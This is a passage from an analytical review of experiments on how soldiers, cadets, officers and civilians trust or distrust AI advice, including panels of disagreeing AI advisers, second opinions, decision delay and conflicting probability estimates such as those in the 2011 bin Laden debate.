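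The bottom row is close to those figures. It comes from a regression, a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues used to compare the groups while holding AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex constant. The model covers 870 trials with wrong advice. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. The higher figures are the ones to use for estimating how likely a person is to accept a machine's mistake.

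The third row may be weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it appears. Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but they acknowledge that participants may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the machine. A larger problem is that the trial totals probably include every easier trial with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier trials each should have produced about 524 such trials, and 702 civilians about 1,560. The actual totals are close to these, at 516 and 1,592.

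Participants counted as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would therefore count as having rejected correct advice. If half the advice was correct, participants in both groups "rejected" about 90 per cent of the correct advice. That rate is implausibly high as a measure of distrust, but it would make sense if much of the advice confirmed answers people had already given. The 44 and 45 per cent figures therefore cannot show how often people refused a correction.

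Even real refusals might not have reflected aversion to the algorithm, because its advice was right only half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. Participants didn't know this, and those who read that the algorithm had been extensively tested had some reason to expect better. But the advice was useful only as a prompt to look again. A cadet who could identify 77 per cent of aircraft unaided, the average in practice, would have lost accuracy by deferring to it.

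### Whether training explains the difference

The difference in commission errors is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may have helped, but they accept that their study cannot prove it, because they did not randomly assign people to training and the two groups differed in several other ways.

The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had spread widely. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is sound, but three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have changed how readily people trust a machine's advice, even if they learned nothing about how chatbots work.

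The groups also differed in skill. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer, and some may not have been trying. Someone who chose at random both times would start with the right answer in half of the trials with wrong advice, and would abandon it in half of those. This would produce an apparent commission error in 25 per cent of these trials without any trust in the machine. Carelessness could therefore account for much of the civilian rate of 18.2 per cent.

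The regression still finds a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation, though a score out of five is a crude measure of ability. The same regression also weakens the case for AI education. Cadets averaged higher on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25), but AI background did not predict commission errors after adjusting for membership of the West Point group. The difference between the groups may instead come from military training, the motivation of students in a class, or something about the people who choose to attend West Point.

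Averaged over human and AI advisers, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. For the matched civilians, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. These rates are hard to reconcile with the study's summary tables, which put overall switching about twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians. Cadets switched less than civilians in both sets of figures.

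Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, and an officer would want to do the same with a new targeting tool. Doing so could not improve accuracy in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were right equally often. The result shows that cadets noticed a sign of quality, but not that they could spot a bad recommendation from a good system.

The design also does not test for omission errors, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no prompt. When no advice arrived, the participant's first answer simply became final. Cadets also differ from other members of the armed forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on both studies, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Finding out whether similar instruction would help other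 soldiers requires tests of the training itself.

### Strike approvals in Israel

*Black Box Warfare*, a much larger military study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, points more clearly towards distrust. The team built a replica of a real military targeting system's interface and functions and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they planned to present target intelligence from either AI or human analysts and see whether people deferred more to AI.

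In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was especially large when the expected collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property) was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

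More detailed information removed the gap between human and machine sources. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the additions were "explainable AI" features, meaning displays that help a user understand the basis of a recommendation. They reportedly reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. According to a reader's summary below Schneier's post, scenarios in the second experiment showed three pieces of source data behind each recommendation. If only the second experiment included the extra detail, other differences between the two experiments could also have contributed to the change.

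The sample and realistic interface make this study closer to a targeting cell than the aircraft test is. But it mainly compares approval rates for two sources, which cannot show whether people trusted either one too much. Suppose half of all proposed strikes are mistakes and officers cannot tell good proposals from bad. If they approve 70 per cent of proposals from human analysts and 60 per cent of proposals from the AI system, they trust the AI less but still approve 60 per cent of its mistakes.

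For the same reason, lower approval is algorithm aversion only if the machine's intelligence deserved as much weight as the analysts'. When many civilians could die, an officer might reasonably demand more from a system that gives only a conclusion than from human analysts, who can be held responsible and can usually answer follow-up questions. Participants' greater willingness to approve the recommendation when they had extra data may have been good calibration if the data let them check it, but would be a danger if the data merely made the screen look more authoritative. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by attaching equally detailed data to wrong recommendations and counting how many people still approve them.

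A reader commenting on Schneier's post offers another possible explanation, that people were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The reader contrasts the results with reports that Israeli operators approved targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, so the contrast may be smaller than it seems. Still, soldiers assessing a few invented strikes don't face a quota, a queue of targets or a commander pressing for an answer.

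### Labels over a video feed

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested advice shown on a gunner's screen. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds. They played the operator of a remote weapon covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. An unknown person appeared, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera. The trainees could fire by clicking a mouse, but their orders required them to positively identify hostile intent first.

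Some scenes had no labels. Others had boxes and captions that imitated object-recognition software, and some of these were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own eyes. They also note that the briefing had warned trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

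The trainees sometimes misjudged what they could see for themselves. In the first set of scenes, they were far less likely to choose correctly when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. If the statistical model is a standard logit, which converts a score into a probability, its estimates for the higher-resolution video imply correct choices about 93 per cent of the time with a rifle and 29 per cent with a camera. Most of the errors would then have been shots at someone who posed no threat. An accurate label could have helped a great deal in the camera scenes, but the analysis detected no overall benefit from accurate labels.

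With only 81 trainees, though, the study could have missed a real effect. In the second set of scenes at higher resolution, the estimated effect of accurate labels was 0.44 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with both no effect and a large improvement. The study is fair evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey a caption on a screen, but weaker evidence that captions make no difference. It also applies to people who can see the target for themselves, which a commander who receives a ranked list of targets from hundreds of sensors usually cannot do.

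### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers are closer to high command than cadets are, since the armed forces draw their generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine invented accounts of the Army using a new AI technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of these accounts, including accuracy, human control, civilian deaths, soldiers saved and legal oversight. This method, called a conjoint survey, estimates how much each feature affects an overall rating.

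Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The risk of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when that risk was highest. International regulation raised trust, but an adversary's use of the same technology made no clear difference. Lushenko wrote in an earlier account of the survey, Brookings' *Trust but verify*, that the officers questioned the merits of working with machines in this way.

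The answers suggest that senior officers do not trust or distrust all AI alike. Their concern about civilian deaths fits the Israeli results. But the scenarios told officers how many civilians had died and how much the system had contributed to the mission, which a commander cannot know when deciding whether to follow advice. Many of the ratings concerned autonomous weapons or other technologies rather than decision-support systems. An officer who rates a system at 0.59 may still follow its advice in a crisis, and Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that affect crisis decisions.

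### How bias and aversion can both be real

Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical writers for assuming, often without evidence, that people will approve a machine's targets automatically. The military experiments support that criticism. Kahn and colleagues say over-trust has received more attention than under-trust because AI errors are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, and because people tend to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction. A strike on the wrong building therefore gets more scrutiny than a good warning that someone ignored, even when the consequences are equally serious.

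Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had a machine with people who did not. Kahn and colleagues compared decisions with the correct answer, while the Israeli team compared a machine with human analysts. These findings don't contradict each other, because a person could do worse with an aid than without one, follow some of its wrong advice and still prefer a human source.

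The same officer can also make both kinds of error. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an officer who can't tell good advice from bad follows it in 70 per cent of cases. The officer will accept 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and reject 24 of the 80 right ones. Following the system in 90 per cent of cases would reduce mistaken rejections to 8 but raise mistaken acceptances, or commission errors, to 18. To reduce both, the officer has to get better at spotting which recommendations are wrong, perhaps by checking another source.

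Conditions seem to explain much of the remaining difference. In the older flight study, the computer monitored the aircraft continuously, and students could gradually leave the instruments to it. In the aircraft test, people had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which gave them an answer of their own to defend. Australian trainees could see the target and had been warned about errors. Israeli participants faced decisions with obvious moral consequences. Apart from the continuous monitoring, these features all give people a reason to think for themselves, and a busy headquarters may have none of them. Its staff may see the machine's answer first, have no access to the raw data and process so many recommendations that each one seems routine.

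Cadets saw only ten test aircraft and the Australian trainees watched only 12 scenes, too few for anyone to become used to a dependable machine. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that complacency is most likely after a system has been right many times. An officer's scepticism towards an unfamiliar tool is therefore weak evidence of how the same officer will treat it after six months of good results. A much better test would follow military users for that long and then introduce a few errors and missed alerts.

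Organisations can also create over-reliance that these tests would not detect. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a rule may privately doubt the algorithm and show no automation bias in an experiment, but the headquarters will still act on bad advice.

So far, these experiments give little support to the claim that soldiers generally defer to AI, and only slightly more to the claim that they generally distrust it. The evidence for distrust is strongest for strike decisions in which civilians may die and the system explains little. The evidence for over-reliance is strongest for long monitoring tasks with dependable machines, but it comes mainly from civilian participants.

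Single-adviser experiments also offer limited evidence about conflicting advice when the machine contradicts a person's first answer. In the aircraft test, most people kept their answer when this happened. But they had no option to wait or ask for more information, so the test could not have shown anyone freezing. A second adviser complicates the choice because it can agree with the person or with the first machine, and both machines can make the same mistake.

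## Experiments with several AI advisers

People who consult several AI advisers can see how the advisers split and treat that split as evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use this evidence. They gave 348 online workers panels of one, three or five AI advisers, which often disagreed.

### Panels of one, three and five

Each participant made 50 predictions of a single type. Some read a short profile and judged whether an American in the mid-1990s earned more than $50,000 a year. Others judged whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants gave an answer, read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and then answered again. Before seeing any advice, they were right 64 per cent of the time.

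The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of questions about the case. Each tree was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70 per cent), so the advisers in larger panels were no more accurate than those in smaller ones.

Participants did better with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On income, those with three advisers were right 73.7 per cent of the time, against 70.6 per cent with one. On dating, the median score rose from 64 to 68 per cent. Panel size had no significant effect on predictions of reoffending. Participants with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task, though the difference on dating was close to significant. There was also no significant difference between three advisers and five. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from five.

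Larger panels did not make people much more deferential overall, and how the panel divided mattered far more than its size. In the income task, participants who disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer 54 per cent of the time with one adviser, 64 per cent with three and 60 per cent with five, but these differences were not statistically significant.

### Unanimous, four to one, three to two

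The table shows results for panels of five. The upper rows show how often participants switched to the majority's answer when they disagreed with it. The lower rows show how often participants kept their answer when they were right and the majority was wrong.

| | All five agree | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the majority** | | | |
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
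| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| **Kept a correct answer** | | | |
| Income | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Dating | 44% | 62% | 67% |

On income, people switched significantly less often under a three-to-two split than under either of the other levels of agreement, but the drop from 88 to 74 per cent between those other two was not significant. On reoffending and dating, all three levels differed significantly. The lower rows are much less certain. Their only significant difference was on income, where the figure rose from 20 per cent with unanimous panels to 68 per cent with three-to-two panels. The income figures come from 28 people.

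Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 6. On income, a unanimous panel raised average confidence from 4.16 to 4.59, while a three-to-two split lowered it from 3.79 to 3.17. Three-to-two splits also significantly lowered confidence on reoffending, but not on dating. Tsuchiya and Baba write that even one dissenting AI can make people more cautious. In their panels of three, confidence fell on every task when one adviser dissented, but in panels of five, a single dissenter did not significantly change it on any task.

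Advice from panels split four to one made final answers more accurate than first answers on all three tasks, but advice from panels split three to two did not significantly improve accuracy on any of them.

### Conformity or sound inference

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that unanimous panels create pressure to conform and so lead to over-reliance, while near-even splits cause confusion and hesitation. They accept that people may also have been using the majority as a statistical guide, and good reasoning would produce much of the same pattern.

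If the five advisers err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous panel would be right 99 per cent of the time, a four-to-one majority 93 per cent and a three-to-two majority 70 per cent, the same as a single adviser. A participant who disagrees with the majority should also count their own answer, which is right 64 per cent of the time. This lowers the majority's chance of being right to 97, 88 and 57 per cent respectively. A well-calibrated participant would therefore nearly always switch when the panel was unanimous or divided four to one, but would gain little by switching when it was divided three to two. Lower confidence after a close split is also reasonable.

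But the trees were not independent, because Tsuchiya and Baba drew them from one larger model trained on a single set of 500 cases. On the income task, when a unanimous panel contradicted a participant, the participant's final answer was right only 56 per cent of the time. Participants kept their own answer in 12 per cent of these cases and switched to the panel's in the rest, so the panel's accuracy could differ from that figure by at most 12 percentage points. The panel was therefore right in between 44 and 68 per cent of these cases, far below the 97 per cent that independent advisers would have achieved.

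On this task, people relied on unanimous panels more than the panels' accuracy warranted. Social conformity is not needed to explain this, because someone who reasonably assumed that the five advisers had judged independently would have made the same mistake.

There is little direct evidence of social pressure. In the main study, participants' average ratings of the pressure they felt from the AI never exceeded 1.6 out of 6. Tsuchiya and Baba checked 18 correlations between how often people switched and how pushy or intelligent they found the AI. Three were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. They also gave 88 of the participants panels of three advisers with photographs, names and a conversational style, but these features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

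Earlier work with robots is also mixed. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people sat among actors who all gave the same obviously wrong answer to a simple visual question, and went along with them about a third of the time. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two versions with robots, of which one found significant conformity and the other did not.

A single AI that gives reasons may be as persuasive as a group of people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas along with advice that usually went against common moral views. Some heard six actors agree on an answer during a video call. Others heard what they believed was an AI give an answer, either alone or with a short justification. On a measure where lower scores mean more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the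 AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The comparison between the actors and the AI that gave reasons is uneven, because the actors gave none. But the experiment suggests that a commander could give more weight to one system that explains its advice than to several that do not.

### Splits and hard cases

Tsuchiya and Baba let the trees' own outputs determine which cases divided the panel. A case that divides five similar models probably has mixed evidence. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in medical imaging, where scans on which two models disagreed often showed subtle or ambiguous signs, such as early clouding of the lung. People may therefore have done badly under three-to-two splits because the cases were hard, rather than because the disagreement confused them.

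The income results fit that explanation. When the advisers split three to two, participants switched to the majority in 31 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They could not tell when a narrow majority was right, so the advice could not help them. When the advisers split four to one, participants switched in 80 per cent of disagreements when the majority was right and 49 per cent when it was wrong.

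The questionnaire answers show little sign of general confusion. In the income task, participants with one, three and five advisers rated how much the AI had confused them at 2.40, 2.41 and 2.43 out of 6. The question covered the whole session, so the ratings could fail to reflect confusion over particular cases. Some participants wrote that disagreement had confused them. Tsuchiya and Baba do not report decision times, which would have been better evidence of hesitation.

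*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI system gave everyone an overall verdict on each car. Half the participants also saw the two assessments behind it, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. The researchers avoided the problem of hard cases by choosing the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether the two assessments agreed or not.

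When the assessments agreed, showing them increased how often people followed a correct verdict, from 71 to 80 per cent, but reduced how often they overruled a wrong one, from 38 to 25 per cent. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. People followed correct verdicts about 69 per cent of the time and overruled wrong ones about 46 per cent of the time either way.

Visible agreement therefore persuaded people even when it carried no information. This was understandable, since they could not have known that and agreement is usually some evidence. More surprisingly, visible conflict neither helped people catch errors nor put them off good advice. This may be partly because nobody had told them what the conflict meant. Some people saw explanations, but these supported each assessment separately and did not cover why the two differed. All the assessments came from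 one language model, GPT-5.1, so the experiment tested conflict within a system, not between rival systems.

### A second opinion

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied the simplest kind of conflict, in which one adviser contradicts another. In three preregistered experiments, American online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model recommended an answer for each review and was right on 15.

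In the first experiment, with 428 people, a control group saw only the AI's recommendation. Three other groups also saw another worker's answer on every review, which matched the AI's about 77, 51 or 30 per cent of the time, depending on the group. All three groups accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than the control group did, but also rejected more of its right ones. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's.

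A regression on these results implies that a typical participant judging a single review with no second opinion would follow the AI 87 per cent of the time when it was right and 79 per cent when it was wrong. If a worker who usually agreed with the AI contradicted it, those rates would fall to 67 and 55 per cent. The contradiction made people trust the AI less without making them much better at telling when it was wrong. When the second opinion matched the AI, people did not rely on the AI any more than the control group did.

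Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the main system is right. In the group whose second opinions usually matched the AI, people accepted wrong answers 12 percentage points less often and rejected right answers 6 points more often. With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, that prevents 3 errors per 100 decisions and adds between 4 and 5. The two effects would balance if the AI were right about 66 per cent of the time. If headquarters staff reacted the same way, a routine second opinion would reduce their errors if their system were less accurate than that, and increase them if it were more accurate.

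People took slightly longer when second opinions often contradicted the AI, by about 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations over the control group. Some extra time on a disputed case is sensible. People whose second opinions contradicted the AI most often were also more confident in their correct answers than the control group was, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba's participants lost confidence when panels split.

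Half of these participants finished the first experiment in under three minutes, although the 20 reviews together ran to nearly 6,000 words, so most cannot have read them closely. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used agreement between the advisers as a shortcut for judging how good the AI was, as one would expect of people who were skimming. An analyst who studies the underlying intelligence might use a second opinion differently.

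In the second experiment, with 516 people, researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm. The label did not significantly change how much they relied on the main AI. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group. The answers attributed to the second AI were the same human answers under a new label, so the experiment shows how people react to the idea of a second AI. A real second AI would probably share more of the first model's mistakes.

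The third experiment had 336 participants, and those outside the control group saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Only about a third of them did. Having the option did not slow their decisions, but they still rejected more correct advice than the control group. Lu and colleagues then took the 31 people who had requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and compared them with 31 similar people from the control group. The 31 who had requested opinions accepted 47 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61 per cent for the other 31, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers.

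This is the most promising result in the three experiments, but also one of the least certain. The comparison was exploratory, and although it matched people on traits such as age, education and their score on a short reasoning test, those who asked for a second opinion may simply have been more careful. They were also barely better than chance at knowing when to ask. They asked for a second opinion on 51 per cent of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47 per cent of those it got right.

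### The effect of a single dissenter

Research on people suggests that a single dissenter can greatly reduce conformity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that conformity in Asch's experiments fell from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent when one other person in the room gave the correct answer.

AI dissenters have had a smaller effect than the human ally in Asch's experiments. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of five AI advisers, one dissenter cut the rate at which participants switched their answers from 67 to 38 per cent on reoffending and from 65 to 42 per cent on dating. It did not significantly reduce switching on income. Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, so an ally only had to confirm it, whereas people predicting whether a stranger will reoffend have no such answer in view.

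The tasks also had only two possible answers, so whenever the majority contradicted a participant, the dissenter agreed with the participant. When a staff is choosing among several courses of action, a dissenting system could disagree with both the majority and the commander, a situation these tasks did not test.

An argument from the dissenting adviser may help reduce automation bias. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) reports that people agreed with fewer of a model's wrong predictions when they saw an explanation for the opposite answer alongside the model's own explanation than when they saw only the model's. People's trust in the model fell, but overall accuracy did not fall significantly.

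Whether the screen shows an overall verdict alongside the conflicting advice may also matter. Lu and colleagues' participants saw two contradictory answers and had to choose between them, and the contradiction changed what they did. The used-car buyers saw conflicting assessments under an overall verdict, and mostly treated the verdict as if there were no conflict. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the verdict is only a possible explanation for the different results. If it is the right one, a headquarters display that shows a combined recommendation above its conflicting inputs could leave the commander as deferential as one that hides the conflict.

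### From online tasks to command

Like the aircraft test, these experiments cannot show whether conflicting advice stops people from deciding, because participants had to choose between two answers in every trial. For someone who would have put off the decision in real life, the data show a low confidence rating or a slightly slower response.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could answer "I don't know". They did so 44 per cent of the time without AI advice and 3 per cent of the time with it, while their accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent. This suggests that advice can lead people to answer when they should hold back, which is the opposite of freezing. The experiment used only one AI adviser, and adding a second that disagreed might restore some of their caution.

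The consequences of error also differ between these tasks and military command. In the tasks, one wrong answer was as bad as the other, so it made sense to choose whichever answer seemed more likely. A captain who needs strong evidence before firing can be right to hold fire when the advisers disagree.

The participants were civilians with little at stake, and most had no special knowledge of their task. They did not know the advisers' records, whereas a staff may have used its systems for months and learned which ones to doubt. West Point cadets were also less likely than comparable civilians to adopt a single AI's mistakes. The exact switching rates are therefore poor predictions for a command post. The general tendencies are more likely to carry over, because people gave weight to agreement on quite different tasks, and in both settings they could not check whether the advisers had reached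 that agreement independently.

Medicine would be a closer comparison, since doctors are trained, their mistakes can kill, and medical AI systems often disagree. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five systems on 150 primary care cases. All five gave the right diagnosis first in 70 cases and all five missed it in eight, so the systems were split in the other 72. In nine of those, only one system was right, so a doctor could not have reached the right diagnosis by following the majority. In seven of the eight cases that every system missed, every physician did too. The study compared doctors with the systems but did not test how doctors respond to conflicting advice.

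*Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advice, lists how people react to conflicting AI advisers as a question for future work. It notes that people give less weight to human advisers who disagree and suggests that this tendency could be stronger with AI.

In a registered trial, *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice*, Kitadai and Nakamoto (2026) planned to have at least 440 people count objects in pictures and then receive advice from one or several humans, or from one or several AI systems. The registry entry gives no results. It describes only four pictures, all of a type that AI systems tend to get wrong, so the trial could show whether people are more likely to adopt an error when more advisers make it, but not whether they can tell good panels of advisers from bad ones.

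The experiments on soldiers, cadets and trainee officers described earlier did not give them rival AI systems to choose between, and the tests of rival advisers used civilians. Armed forces may have run such tests on their own staff without publishing them. A useful test would give trained staff the same cases with and without a dissenting system, randomize when the systems disagree, penalize one type of error more than the other, and let participants delay a decision for a known penalty.

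## Studies of delay and of conflicting probability estimates

Most experiments with AI advisers required an answer in every trial, so they provide little evidence about when commanders stall. Better evidence comes from research on shoppers, emergency commanders and intelligence officials, who could wait, decline to answer or ask for more information, though little of this research involves AI.

### Why people put off a choice

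In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir proposed that people are more likely to delay a decision, or to look for new options, when their existing options are hard to choose between. In one experiment, students imagined passing a shop during a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony CD player for $99, well below its list price, 66 per cent said they would buy it and 34 per cent said they would wait and learn more. When a second group could also buy a top-of-the-range Aiwa player for $169, also a bargain, 46 per cent chose to wait and the rest split evenly between the two players. A third group was offered the Sony and an inferior Aiwa for $105, and only 24 per cent chose to wait.

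In classical decision theory, people give each option a value and choose the one with the highest value. A second bargain should then never make waiting more popular, because anyone who preferred the Sony to waiting can still buy it. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) argue that people look for reasons that will justify a choice to themselves and to others. The low price was a good reason to buy the Sony until another good player appeared next to it.

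Some of the waiting may have been sensible, since a shopper who knows little about CD players and sees two attractive ones at very different prices has reason to learn more before buying. The increase from 34 to 46 per cent is also close to the smallest difference that a study with groups of about 120 people can reliably detect. Forty later replications, with 26,703 participants in total, failed to establish a robust link between difficult trade-offs and delay. Some repeated the original experiments and others tested the same idea in new ways.

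The importance of a decision may affect delay more than conflict between the options does. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, however hard the options were to choose between. They did this even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. Importance made no difference only when one option was clearly best. If officers behave the same way, they will be tempted to wait in a crisis whether or not their systems agree. An investigator could then wrongly blame conflicting advice for a commander's delay.

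In the five studies in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, time pressure made people less likely to put off a difficult choice when the options shared the same drawbacks and differed in their attractions, but not when they shared the same attractions and differed in their drawbacks. A captain who must risk either shooting down an airliner or losing the ship faces something closer to the second kind of choice. But the studies were about consumer decisions, and they belong to the line of research that the replications have called into question.

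### Commanders choosing between bad options

The psychologists Laurence Alison, Nicola Power and Neil Shortland have studied how soldiers and police, fire and ambulance commanders choose between bad options. They use the term decision inertia for when people keep deliberating over the same options although there is nothing useful left to learn. This is almost the same as a stalled decision. It can happen without conflicting advice, because a commander with a single clear report can still find every option unacceptable.

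The research combines interviews about real incidents, including the hardest decisions soldiers faced in Iraq and Afghanistan, with observation of emergency services during simulated disasters. Unlike online experiments, it studied trained people, and the real decisions could lead to deaths. But interviewees describe a past decision knowing its outcome, and asking about the hardest cases cannot show how often commanders stall. In a large exercise, unclear goals, missing information and disputes between agencies occur together, so it is hard to tell which caused a delay. The work is good evidence that experienced commanders sometimes stall, but it does not isolate conflicting advice as a cause.

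### A vague range or two precise figures

Probabilistic ambiguity can arise when two systems agree on a vague range, such as a 20 to 70 per cent chance that an aircraft is hostile, or when they give precise figures that conflict, such as 20 per cent and 70 per cent.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two sources that agreed on an ambiguous message to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, even when the information was equivalent. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. When the outcome was bad, however, preferences split almost evenly. Military warnings mostly concern bad outcomes, so commanders may have only a weak aversion to conflicting warnings.

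Aversion to conflicting estimates may also depend on whether people can compare them with vague ones. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* describes an experiment in which people chose between a small certain sum and a chance of a larger one. They treated the gamble the same way whether its odds were given as a range or as two conflicting figures. But when they chose between two gambles that differed only in this respect, they overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflicting figures. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) sets out a similar design with a certain $5, prizes of up to $120 and odds such as 25 and 75 per cent.

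A commander in a crisis is usually in the first position, with one set of forecasts and a decision to make about the world. An official buying software is in the second, with a choice between a display that shows a range and one that shows two conflicting figures. That official might reject the display with conflicting figures even if commanders would use both displays equally well.

In another experiment, 61 engineering students in Paris imagined that they might lose €1,000. Two experts gave their views of the risk, and a series of choices showed how large a guaranteed loss each student considered as bad as that risk.

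| What the experts said about the risk | Average certain loss judged equally bad |
|---|---|
| Both said 10% | €146 |
| Both said between 0 and 20% | €221 |
| One said 0%, the other 20% | €102 |

The midpoint is 10 per cent in every row, but the vague range made students more pessimistic and the conflict did not. The most likely explanation is that students gave extra weight to an expert who said 0 per cent because that expert sounded certain. A follow-up with students in Rotterdam gave this only slight support. When one expert said 80 per cent and the other said 100, students put the chance of a loss at 91 per cent on average, just above the midpoint of 90. All the losses were hypothetical. Other experiments have found that conflict makes people more pessimistic than a vague range does, perhaps because they feel they must pick one figure and choose the safer one.

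If certainty does attract extra weight, an overconfident AI system could influence a commander more than a less confident system with a better record. A system that reports 99 per cent may be poorly calibrated. None of these experiments measured delay, though, and people who dislike conflicting forecasts may still act on them promptly.

### The bin Laden estimates

In the spring of 2011, American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on journalists' accounts of the debate, which ran through about 40 intelligence reviews. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60 per cent. Most people put it at around 80 per cent, and a few went as low as 30 or 40.

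President Obama complained that the discussion produced "not more certainty but more confusion". According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, he concluded that the odds were about even. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television (clip replayed by WUSF, 2014). In *The Point Of Probabilities*, John Kay disputes that Obama ever settled on 50/50 and says he decided without knowing whether bin Laden was there. On that reading, Obama's remark about a coin toss was an admission of ignorance and should not count as an estimate.

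Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a spread of probabilities always implies a single figure. If one urn holds 40 red marbles in 100 and another holds 80, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60 per cent chance of drawing red. Likewise, a President who finds estimates of 40 and 80 per cent equally believable should act as if the chance were 60 per cent. Averaging estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent gives 69 per cent.

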